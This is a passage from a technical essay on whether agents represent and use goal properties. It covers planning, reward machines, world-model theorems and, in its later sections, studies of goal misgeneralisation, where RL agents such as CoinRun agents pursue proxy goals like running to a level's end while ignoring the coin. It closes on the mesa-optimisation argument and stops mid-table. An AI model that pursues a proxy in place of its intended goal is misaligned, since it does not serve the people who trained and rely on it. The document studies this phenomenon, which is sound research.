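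PRODIGY limited the time it spent checking rules by simplifying them and then monitoring them in use. In *Learning Search Control Knowledge* (1991), a review of Minton's book of the same name, Zito-Wolf reported that the planner typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. It discarded the rest because checking them took more time than it estimated they saved, even though they followed logically from what it already knew. With the remaining rules, PRODIGY solved problems two to three times faster in block stacking, a robot domain with several rooms, and job-shop scheduling, which was close to the speedup from hand-written rules. Both the simplification and the monitoring were critical to this result.

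The speedup is smaller than one might hope. If a rule removes one of four options at every step, it should cut the search by a factor of about 18 for a ten-step plan and about 315 for a twenty-step plan. Zito-Wolf points out that Minton's measurements don't clearly show savings growing with problem size in this way. He also notes that the monitoring could misjudge a good rule, because poor rules diluted the savings measured for the good one.

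Most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with each other, rather than from successes. One possible reason, which Zito-Wolf takes from later work by Oren Etzioni, is that explanations of success tend to be recursive, like the definition of a winning move in chess. A proof that applies such a definition ten times gives a rule for solutions of that length, whereas a proof of failure can often stop at one condition that can't hold. But PRODIGY's way of selecting examples also gave it fewer opportunities to learn from success, and later tests in *COMPOSER*, a paper on a probabilistic approach to the utility problem, cast doubt on how effective nonrecursive rules are. So it isn't clear that learning what makes plans fail is generally more useful than learning what makes them succeed.

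The utility problem also means that a system that doesn't use a property may once have had a correct rule for it and dropped the rule because applying it took too much computation.

### Planning with a goal one can read

A planner that can read its goal can also save effort by working backwards from it, a method that Pollock, in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, traces back at least to Aristotle. The planner looks for an action that would achieve the goal in certain circumstances, then makes those circumstances its new goal, and continues until it reaches circumstances that already hold. For instance, you can light a fire by lighting a match if you have a match and tinder. Having a match and having tinder become two subgoals, and since a single action will rarely achieve both, the planner makes a plan for each and merges the plans.

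The merged plan may fail even if each part works alone. In the coin-collecting game from earlier, a player might have enough fuel to fetch either of two distant coins but not both. The goal test ignores fuel, so the planner can't find this conflict by reading the goal. It also has to know what its actions use up. Standard planning programs rule out such conflicts before they propose a plan. Pollock argues that an agent in a complex environment can't always do this, so it should propose the merged plan provisionally and withdraw it if it discovers a conflict.

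Another method is to count how many parts of the goal each state satisfies and explore the states with the highest counts first. This doesn't require a description of what the actions do, so it also works with a simulator that just returns the next state, as in *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects*.

| What the planner has | Search forwards | Count satisfied parts | Work backwards |
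| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no goal test and a simulator | Yes | No | No |
| Readable goal and a simulator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Readable goal and described actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A planner that can read the goal can need far less search than one that has only a yes-or-no test. Suppose the player is on a 10 × 10 grid with plenty of fuel. With four coins, there are 100 × 2⁴ = 1,600 combinations of position and coins collected, and a planner with a yes-or-no test can check them all. With forty coins, there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁴. A planner that can read the goal can fetch one coin at a time and then go to the final square. That takes 41 searches of at most 100 squares each, so at most 4,100 squares in total. The planner will find a route this way, though it may not be the shortest.

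Counting how many parts of the goal are satisfied can also mislead a planner. If the player starts at (1,1), where the game has to end, one part is already satisfied. Leaving to fetch a coin lowers the count to zero, so a planner that rejected every move that lowered the count would never leave. The count is therefore safer as a guide to which states to try first than as a condition that every move must meet. It works best when the planner can change one part of the goal without affecting the others.

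### Planning with a yes-or-no test

A planner with a closed test can still search for a plan if it can predict the effects of its actions. Dittadi and Bolander (2018), in *Learning to Plan from Raw Data in Grid-based Games*, trained neural networks to make these predictions for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each action had its own network, which predicted how the small area around the agent would change. The planner used those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves and applied a yes-or-no goal test to the resulting states.

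After training on a single level, the agent could solve others. It could also pursue a different goal, getting at least one box next to each target, with only a change to the goal test and no further training. A conventional reinforcement learner would normally need to learn a new policy from the new reward.

The planner thus succeeded at a goal it hadn't seen in training without learning any features that successful plans share. It arguably still has the full relation between plans and goals in the form of a procedure, since it can compute whether a given plan achieves a given goal by simulating the plan and testing the final state. So its success may not be a counterexample to the claim that a system needs an abstract representation to deal with new goals. But the procedure gives it no shortcut for finding a plan that passes. Success on a new goal is therefore weak evidence of an abstract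 representation unless the tester also looks at how much search the system needed.

Dittadi and Bolander used plain breadth-first search, which tries all shorter sequences before longer ones, on the smaller levels. For levels of 30 × 30 squares with eight boxes, they guided the search with a simple heuristic specific to the game. Eight boxes on an empty board of that size have about 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so it isn't surprising that the search needed guidance. A person supplied the heuristic, which gave the search information about progress that the yes-or-no test couldn't provide.

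A planner may be able to recover some of this information by querying the test. If it has one successful state and can submit variations on it, it can change one feature at a time. In the coin game, removing any coin would make the test fail, while changing the amount of fuel would make no difference. The planner would learn which features matter with one query per feature, which is enough if the goal is a simple list of requirements. But if the goal were to hold an even number of coins, changing any one coin would also make the test fail, and the planner could wrongly conclude that it needed exactly the coins it had. It would have to change two coins at once to discover the mistake. The planner also needs a successful state to start from, which may be the hardest thing to find on a large problem.

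### Showing a learner the structure of its reward

Reward machines make a similar difference to reinforcement learners. In the earlier example of fetching coffee and taking it to the office, the machine tracks which stage the agent has reached. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a seven-cell corridor, with the coffee at the left end and the office at the right end. It gets a reward of 1 when it arrives at the office with coffee, and the attempt ends. It has to go left from the middle cell at first and right through the same cell later, so if it sees only its current cell, no fixed choice of move for each cell will complete the errand. The agent can complete it if it also sees the machine's state, which is either "no coffee yet" or "has coffee".

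Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate Q of the value of each action in each state. After a move from state x to state x′ by action a, it makes the update

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α[r + γ max Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a)].

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, α sets the size of the adjustment, and the maximum is over the actions b available in x′. If the attempt ends, the next-state term is zero. In the corridor, the state x consists of the agent's cell and whether the agent has coffee.

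If all estimates start at zero and the agent moves at random, turning back whenever it reaches an end, it needs an average of 27 moves to reach the coffee and another 36 to reach the office. The first reward, after an average of 63 moves, changes only the estimate for the final move. Each later success changes estimates at least one move further back, so the estimate for the first move of the shortest route may not change until the ninth success.

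An agent that can read the machine can learn before it completes the errand. If it enters the office without coffee, it gets no reward, but it can work out from the machine that the same step with coffee would have earned 1, and make a second update using that. On average, it first reaches the office after 27 moves, so it gets its first information about the reward in less than half the time. It can also use every other move to update its estimates for both stages. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this kind of counterfactual experience as one way to exploit a reward machine. The second update is valid here because moves along the corridor have the same effect with or without coffee. If coffee slowed the agent down, the agent would have to account for that.

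The advantage grows with the number of stages. Suppose a task has ten stages and random exploration gets through each one half the time before a mistake ends the attempt. An agent that sees only the final reward gets it once in 1,024 attempts on average. An agent that can read the machine can tell when it has completed the first stage, which happens in about half of its attempts, and it can practise that stage before moving on. This helps explain the faster learning that Toro Icarte and colleagues observed.

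### Inferring the machine

An agent can also try to infer the machine from experience. One approach is to record sequences of events and rewards, find the smallest machine that reproduces them all, and search again whenever a new sequence contradicts it. Suppose going straight to the office earns nothing, while getting coffee and then going to the office earns 1. A machine with only one working state can't reproduce both results, because it would have to give the same reward for "office" each time. A machine that enters a second state after the coffee can reproduce both, but so can one that changes state after any event. If the agent picks up the mail, goes to the office and earns nothing, it can rule out the latter machine.

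A machine inferred this way is an abstract representation that the agent has learned from its rewards and can use to choose better actions. But the agent still needs suitable events to describe its experience. If it can't detect coffee, both of the original sequences look like "office", one with a reward and one without. No deterministic machine can produce both outcomes from the same input, so the agent could tell that its description was incomplete, but not what was missing.

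Finding the machine takes effort too. With two states and three kinds of event, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to specify which state follows each combination. With four states and six kinds of event, there are 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, not counting the possible rewards. Practical methods therefore have to avoid checking every machine, and finding one is worthwhile only if the agent will use it often enough.

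Inference from rewards alone also can't help before the first success. Until then, every recorded reward is zero, so the smallest machine that fits is one that always gives zero reward. On the ten-stage task, an agent exploring at random would still need about 1,024 attempts on average to get a reward that rules this machine out.

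## Does the task require the representation?

A system that can represent and use a property may still perform a task without doing so. Some tasks, however, might be impossible without the representation. If a system succeeds at such a task, a tester can infer, without examining its internals, that it has the representation. This inference relies on the converse claim, that capable systems must have the representation.

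In the ten-switch lock, for example, when every target has exactly two switches on, an agent can match the best average of 23 tries only by trying all 45 two-switch settings before any others. An observer could therefore infer the regularity from the order of the agent's tries, without knowing whether the agent has the rule or just a list of past targets. Matching the best average guarantees that the information is in the agent's behaviour, but doesn't show what form it takes inside the agent.

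Several recent theorems apply this kind of reasoning to a much wider range of tasks. They concern world models, which are information that can be used to predict the effects of actions, rather than the property "achieves the goal".

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model, because an agent can consult the world directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict him by proving that any agent that does well at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

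Their environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has at least two actions, the agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities P, which give the chance of each next state, don't change over time. A world model is a set of estimates P̂ of these probabilities, with a limit on their error.

The simplest goal is to reach one of a given set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a fixed sequence of these subgoals, and its depth, n, is the number of subgoals. Goals can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to work, so a robot that reliably chooses well must be sensitive to that probability.

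An agent, in this setting, is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best agent achieves the goal).

This has to hold for every goal up to depth n. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The condition concerns only results, so it applies to agents of any design, trained by any method.

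The proof works by questioning the agent. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut again. The agent's goal is to do either of two things:

- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times; or
- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The button commits the agent to one alternative. There is no time limit, so the agent can always get back to the door, and its chance of success depends only on the door. The best achievable chances are:

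| k | Red: at most k openings | Blue: more than k openings | Better button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

An ideal agent switches from blue to red when k reaches 3. Someone who saw only these choices could work out that the median number of openings in ten pushes is three, and estimate the probability that a push opens the door as 3/10. The agent's first move is enough to show its choice, so nobody has to push the door. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the full model.

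An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the worse button if that button's chance is at least half the better one's. This is so at k = 2 and at k = 3, so the agent might switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More pushes narrow the range. Each push adds two subgoals (pushing the door and getting the required result) and the button adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. In terms of depth, the error satisfies

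|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.25 at depth 10 and 0.075 at depth 100. So competence at goals with ten subgoals guarantees very little, since the estimate for an even chance could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. But even a poor agent must have a good model if it can handle long enough goals. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, has the same 0.075 limit at depth 892.

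The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If P = 0.01, the limit at depth 100 is about 0.015, so the agent could be treating the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents that have a limited horizon or sometimes fail need to learn only the more common transitions. Such agents could fail to learn about accidents, which are rare but may matter a lot.

The theorem conflicts with Brooks less than it seems to, because it applies to agents that get things right without practising on the spot. In the door example, the agent must choose a button before pushing the door in that attempt. An agent that could try the door first wouldn't need to know the odds beforehand. It would fail the theorem's condition but might still do well at practical tasks that allow some exploration.

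### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate result for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, its policy gives no bound on any individual transition probability.

Suppose the agent can shove the door or kick it, and its goal is to have the door open immediately. It should shove if shoving works 30% of the time and kicking 20%, and also if the figures are 90% and 1%. Its choice shows that shoving is at least as good as kicking, but shoving could still have any probability of working, because kicking could be exactly as good. The proof uses this kind of tie. If every action had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were.

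Longer goals get around this by changing the odds in known ways. If the door opens with probability p on each push, an agent that prefers one opening to four failed pushes in a row implies that p ≥ (1 − p)⁴. If the agent also prefers three failed pushes in a row to one opening, then (1 − p)³ ≥ p. Together, these preferences put p between about 0.276 and 0.318.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, based on comparisons like the last one, in a randomly generated environment. It had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action in each state had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell with more training and deeper goals:

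| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

For every amount of training and every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so none of them met the theorem's condition for any δ below 1. The procedure still worked. The researchers also measured the greatest depth, n, at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04. As n increased, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

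Beyond depth 100, further questions hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably came from the agent's own estimates. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent tries each about 100 times. If it estimates a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries, it will be off by 0.032 on average, which is very close to the error that remained.

This experiment is good evidence that one can recover a model from choices alone, because the procedure had no access to the transition probabilities each agent had estimated. But every agent planned with those estimates, so the experiment doesn't show that agents without a built-in model acquire one. The support for the claim about other kinds of agents comes from the proof.

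### Agents that randomise

The original theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents whose choices involve chance, provided that δ is below one half.

The door shows why this proof needs such a limit. An agent that flips a coin to choose a button, then acts as well as possible, succeeds half the time for every k. No agent succeeds more than all the time, so the coin-flipper always does at least half as well as the best, and it does so without any information about the door. Below one half, the agent has to favour the better button whenever the difference is large enough, and the point at which its preference changes gives the estimate. With m attempts, which make a goal of depth 2m + 1, the error is at most

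√(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this comes to about 0.12, compared with about 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomise. So an agent that randomises still needs a model, but the model can be less accurate.

Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals that the agent has to handle. The goal "at most three openings in ten pushes" allows 176 sequences of results, and each counts as a separate way to succeed in the original proof. A goal that compares a run of openings with a run of failures has only two ways to succeed. Cifuentes proved that these simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise and have δ below one half, and that the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

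### When the agent can't see the state

Real agents usually see only part of what matters. Cifuentes proved that the result for randomising agents still holds if the agent sees only observations that depend on a hidden state. It holds even in an environment where all states look identical, so the agent can never tell where it is.

The goals in the proof don't require the agent to navigate. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it often enough, whether or not it notices. It only has to choose the right button at the start, and it needs the odds to do that. An agent can therefore achieve one of these goals without being able to tell that it has done so. Cifuentes points out that this depends on unlimited time, and that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

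The theorem shows that an agent that meets the condition has the information, but not where the agent would get it or whether any agent could learn to meet the condition. If every state looks the same, the agent can't learn the odds from its own observations, so somebody would have to supply them.

The result also depends on what the goals refer to. In Cifuentes's version, they refer to the hidden states. If they referred to observations instead, and all states produced the same observation, the agent's best choices wouldn't depend on the hidden dynamics, so even a perfect agent's behaviour would give no information about them. Competence therefore requires a model only of the features of the world that affect whether the agent achieves its goals.

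### Average performance and mixtures of tasks

Requiring a minimum level of success on every goal is unrealistic, as the agents in the experiment showed. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only good average performance, and also allows agents to randomise. The argument treats each choice as a bet between two outcomes, one with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m. If w is the probability that the agent backs the wrong one, its regret, meaning its shortfall relative to the best agent, is

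w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

If the outcomes have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a regret of 0.05 means the agent bets wrongly about 6% of the time. If they have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the same regret allows it to bet wrongly 27.5% of the time. At 51% and 49%, it could be wrong every time and have a regret of just under 0.04. To perform well, an agent must get the clear cases right, but it can ignore close ones without adding much to its regret.

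For environments in which the agent sees the state, Nayebi derived an upper limit on the average error of the recovered model. This limit is always larger than the agent's average regret, which makes it demanding in practice. With 20 states, estimating every transition probability as zero gives an average error of only 0.05, since the average probability is 1/20. The guarantee therefore improves on this guess only if the agent's average regret is below 0.05, or below one in a million with a million states. However, most of the test goals concern transitions that never happen, and these easy goals lower a competent agent's average regret, making the requirement less difficult to meet.

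When the agent can't see the state, Nayebi asks what it must be able to predict about future observations. An agent that performs well on average must still get most of the clear bets right, but these bets don't reveal the probabilities behind them. Suppose a hidden coin, which lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.9, determines everything the agent will observe. A perfect agent bets on heads in both cases. To tell the cases apart, one can offer the agent a choice between betting on heads and a lottery with known odds. If the agent prefers the coin to a lottery with a 55% chance of winning, but prefers a lottery with a 65% chance to the coin, it puts the probability of heads between 55% and 65%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that makes no mistakes, this method finds the probability to within 0.05.

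Nayebi's results also show when an agent needs memory. Suppose an office door is open 90% of the time on weekdays and 10% of the time at weekends, and a robot in the corridor has to bet on whether it will open. The corridor looks the same every day. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish weekdays from weekends, it has to bet the same way on both, and its average regret over one weekday and one weekend day is 0.44, however it bets. A robot with low regret on such pairs must therefore remember whether it is a weekday or a weekend.

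Nayebi generalises this to mixtures of tasks. If different conditions reverse the right answer to the same question often enough, an agent with low regret must track the condition. Nayebi compares the internal variables that do this to emotions, because they could influence behaviour across many tasks. The proof supports only the weaker claim that the agent's memory must differ between conditions whenever the difference matters. But if only one bet in a hundred falls at a weekend, a robot that always bets on "open" has an average regret below 0.01 even though it ignores weekends. A high average score is therefore poor evidence about what a system represents in unusual cases.

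### Information in a policy and a component in use

Saying that an agent "contains a world model" ordinarily means that it has some internal part it consults when making decisions. The theorems establish something weaker. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. Some trained networks do plan, but the evidence for that comes from experiments on their internal states.

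A lookup table could list the right first move for every goal. For the door, its entries would be "blue" for k = 0, 1 and 2, and "red" from k = 3 upwards. Anyone who reads these entries can estimate the door's probability as 0.3, so the table contains a world model by the theorem's definition. But the number 0.3 isn't stored anywhere in the table, and nothing in the table uses it to work out the entries.

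One could object that no real agent could be such a table. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so any agent that handles them all must compress them, and a world model is an efficient way to do so. This is a good reason to expect a real model in a very general agent, but it isn't part of the proof. It is also a weaker reason for agents that handle only a modest number of goals, which they could store in other ways.

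The distinction also matters when looking for the model inside a network. To answer one question about the door, a network only needs to produce "red" or "blue". The estimate of 0.3 comes from comparing its answers across many questions, so it doesn't have to appear in the activations for any one question.

The theorems also don't show that the agent has a concept of "achieves the goal" that applies across goals. The agent receives each goal as a readable description, with its subgoals and alternatives spelled out, so it doesn't have to discover what counts as success, whereas an agent given an opaque flag does. The theorems assume that the agent responds correctly to these descriptions and derive what it must have learned about the world.

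An agent with an accurate world model and a readable goal has everything it needs to calculate how likely a plan is to achieve that goal, much like the Sokoban planner, which simulated its moves and tested the results. One could argue that this information is enough, but an agent can have it without doing the calculation. The lookup table has the same information, and it can't evaluate any plan that someone proposes to it.

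### How little one fixed goal requires

All of these results rely on testing the agent with many different goals. An agent with a single fixed goal may need to represent almost nothing. Suppose it is in a corridor of seven cells and each attempted move succeeds 70% of the time. What its choices have to depend on varies greatly with the task:

| Task | What the agent's choices must depend on |
| --- | --- |
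| Reach the right-hand end | Nothing |
| Reach whichever end the tester names | The named end |
| Reach whichever cell the tester names | Whether that cell is to the left or right |
| Choose the likelier of two results of repeated moves | The 70% success rate |

The agent can solve the first task by moving right every time, without detecting where it is or how often its moves succeed. If the attempt ends automatically when the agent reaches the goal, it doesn't need to recognise that it has arrived either. So it can be fully competent at the task without representing what counts as success.

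The good regulator theorem of 1970 has the same problem. People often cite it for the idea that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls, but Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the best controller responds in a fixed way to each situation. A controller that does the same thing in every situation, such as the agent that always goes right, also satisfies this.

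A state abstraction groups states so that an agent treats each group as one state. The theory of state abstraction studies which distinctions between states the agent can ignore. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, says an abstraction should still allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn or construct, and reduce the time needed for planning or learning.

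If the corridor's walls also change colour at random among four colours, there are 28 combinations of cell and colour. An abstraction that ignores colour leaves seven groups, and the agent can still predict its position for any sequence of moves. To predict how long it will take to reach the right-hand end, the agent also needs all seven groups, because each cell is at a different distance. But if it only has to choose the best move, it can treat all 28 combinations as one group. This abstraction fully meets Abel's first requirement, but the second is harder to meet, because an agent has no reason to group all the cells together until it knows that going right is always best.

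In less trivial environments, a system that performs well at a single goal may have only a tiny fraction of the information that a general agent must have. In the experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy for reaching one particular state needs at most one choice of action per state, which takes about 46 bits to store. The full world model has up to 400 independent probabilities.

Even an agent that plans with an explicit model can get by with an inaccurate one. It may only need the model to predict the right values, meaning expected discounted rewards. Two models are value equivalent, relative to a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they always agree on

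r + γE[v(s′)],

the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′.

Suppose an action takes a robot to the kitchen or the hall with equal probability. For the robot's current goal, the kitchen is worth 1 and the hall is worth 0. A false model which predicts that the robot always ends up on the landing, worth 0.5, gives the same expected value as the correct model. A planner that only needs this value can use either model equally well. But if the goal changes to reaching the landing, the false model predicts that the action will always succeed, when in fact it never does.

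Adding more value functions rules out such mistakes. If a value function gives 1 to the kitchen and 0 to every other state, its expected value is the probability of ending up in the kitchen. A model that gets the expected reward and value right for every function of this kind must have every transition probability right. This requires the correct numbers, not just the best choice of action, so an agent can choose perfectly for every one-step goal without its choices revealing any of the probabilities.

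Ignoring a distinction that doesn't matter for one goal can prevent an agent from learning another goal. If the agent in the corridor has come to treat all seven cells as one state and its goal moves to the third cell, it has to go right from the first two cells and left from the last four. Further training won't teach it to do so unless it can learn to tell the cells apart again.

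## Does the training data single the property out?

An agent may be able to represent and use every distinction it needs and still learn the wrong goal. If the office is always at the right-hand end of the corridor, "go to the office" and "go right" earn the same reward on every attempt. More training in that corridor doesn't favor either goal, so which one the agent learns depends on its biases.

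### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents were neural networks whose only input was the screen. They trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels, so memorising a few routes wasn't enough.

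The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. An agent that falls into the first pit has a failure of capability instead. Langosco and colleagues suggest separating the two by asking whether a goal-directed agent or an aimless one would be more likely to take the observed path. On a small grid, they calculated a probability of goal-directedness above 99.9% for paths that led straight to the goal's old position, and about 7% for paths that mostly wandered.

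Other agents trained on mixtures in which some levels had the coin in a random place. With just 2% of such levels, the agents went for the coin far more often, and larger shares helped further. The network and the reward were the same as before, so the network was capable of representing "go to the coin" and acting on it. The first agents failed because the coin was always in the same place in their training levels, so they could get the reward without learning to seek it.

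"Ignored the coin" slightly overstates the result. The researchers made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent runs into it by chance. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the visible coin less often than agents missed the invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on their behavior.

It is also hard to say what the agents learned instead. "Move right" and "go to the wall" worked equally well in training, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the network had a second output, called the critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The two outputs had learned different proxies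 from the same reward, so anyone testing what the agent pursues should specify which output they mean.

### Which feature the agent follows

In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the training was consistent with both goals.

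Brown and Young (2026), however, found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that agents in a similar maze task tended to prefer shape to colour. They trained 108 agents to reach an object such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with another goal. Afterwards, they tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

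The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though training had not prepared them for these choices. When Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs not used in the fitting.

Those preferences also depended on earlier training. Agents still valued features of their first goal after learning the second, even when the second goal lacked them. If both goals shared a feature, the preference for it grew stronger and agents learned less about the new feature. Suppose an agent learns to reach a red cross and then a red diamond. Going to red things already works in the second stage, so there is less pressure to learn about diamonds. Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. A tester who looks only at the last round of training data can therefore misjudge what an agent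 will do.

An agent may also follow different features in different places. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes an agent trained with cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares of each maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent went to the top right corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

### How rare the telling cases can be

If the cheese is nearly always in the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner loses very little on average, just as the robot that ignored weekends lost little when few of its bets fell on them. Training that allows a shortfall this small may never correct the agent's behavior.

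Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy lowers reward, and let ε be the shortfall in reward that training tolerates, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy that pursues the proxy falls short by no more than ε. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy, which depends on the learner's biases.

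They then varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 in three maze games. With ordinary training, telling levels had to make up about 10% of the training levels in a game where the cheese was usually in the corner, but only about 1% in one where it was usually on a dish. The third game rewarded the agent for opening chests with keys. Chests greatly outnumbered keys in most training levels, so collecting every key worked well. When keys were plentiful, agents still collected more than they could use, and preventing this also took about 10% telling levels. These figures, together with the 2% for CoinRun, vary too much to give a general rule.

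Designers can also make better use of the levels they have that distinguish the goal from a proxy. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret (shortfall from the best possible result) when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A procedure that keeps replaying high-regret levels will therefore pick out the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere, even if no one has identified the proxy. If training brings regret below ε on every level, the agent's average result on any mixture of those levels is within ε of the best possible.

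Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that such methods mostly did better than ordinary training. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of levels were telling. The best version, which also made altered copies of levels, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested. But it used the exact best possible score on each level. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, where the agent rarely opened enough chests by chance to reveal how much better it could do. The methods also need a source of telling levels and a correct reward in those levels.

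### Diversity in layouts and in rules

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a network that had learned to play CoinRun. In the third of its five convolutional layers, which process the image, they found features that picked out coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They had much less success finding such features in the other layers. The third layer dealt with the positions of objects, which varied from level to level, while the game's few visual patterns and its rules stayed the same.

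This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features people can interpret tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. Their reason for "only if" is that without diversity, a network can do well by memorising, so nothing favours features that generalise. They are less confident in the "if" part, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

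To test this, they trained two networks on each of several numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features made sense. The averages, rounded, were:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so their training scores didn't indicate a problem. The judgements of whether features were interpretable are weaker evidence. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 53% of the features interpretable and the other found 9%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven.

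Even if an agent can learn the property only when it can represent and use it, that ability doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right goal. These levels differed in layout, but the coin was always at the end, so the 99% in the last row comes from new obstacle courses where heading for the end still led to the coin. The published agent had a feature that detected coins and raised its estimate of success, but it too ran past the coin when someone moved the coin elsewhere.

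Later results suggest that the amount of variety needed depends on the learner. *Latent learning* (2025) tested whether agents in a grid world could use information that hadn't mattered for their task when they learned it. Agents that learned by trial and error did much worse when the number of training maps fell from 3,072 to 100, but agents that imitated an expert managed with 100. *Witness* (2026) trained a model on interactive puzzle games, and the gains carried over to unseen layouts with the same rules even when the training levels were fixed. The model could already complete a few levels before this training, which may be why it didn't simply memorise them. The paper concludes that designers can focus on varying the rules.

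### Do varied tasks lead to a general idea of winning?

In *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, Ruthenis considers an agent that has to play a thousand games with different rules. It could learn separate tricks for each game, plus cues for when to use them, but that takes a lot of memory. A compact summary would keep only what the sets of tricks have in common, which Ruthenis argues is the ability to win, since the details differ from game to game. The agent would then choose actions because they lead to winning, whatever the rules are.

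This extends an argument from a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about when training will produce a system that searches for good actions itself. In its model, an environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total amount P of optimisation effort. It can spend this on tuning the policy for each situation, or on building a search procedure that contributes x in every situation and takes f(x) to build. The best choice is

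x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x].

The first term is the tuning that each situation receives, and it shrinks as N grows because the situations have to share it. The second term doesn't depend on N, because the search procedure can put its full effort into whichever situation comes up. To see the effect, suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x²:

| Situations, N | Tuning per situation | Search per situation | Total without search |
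| --- | --- | --- | --- |
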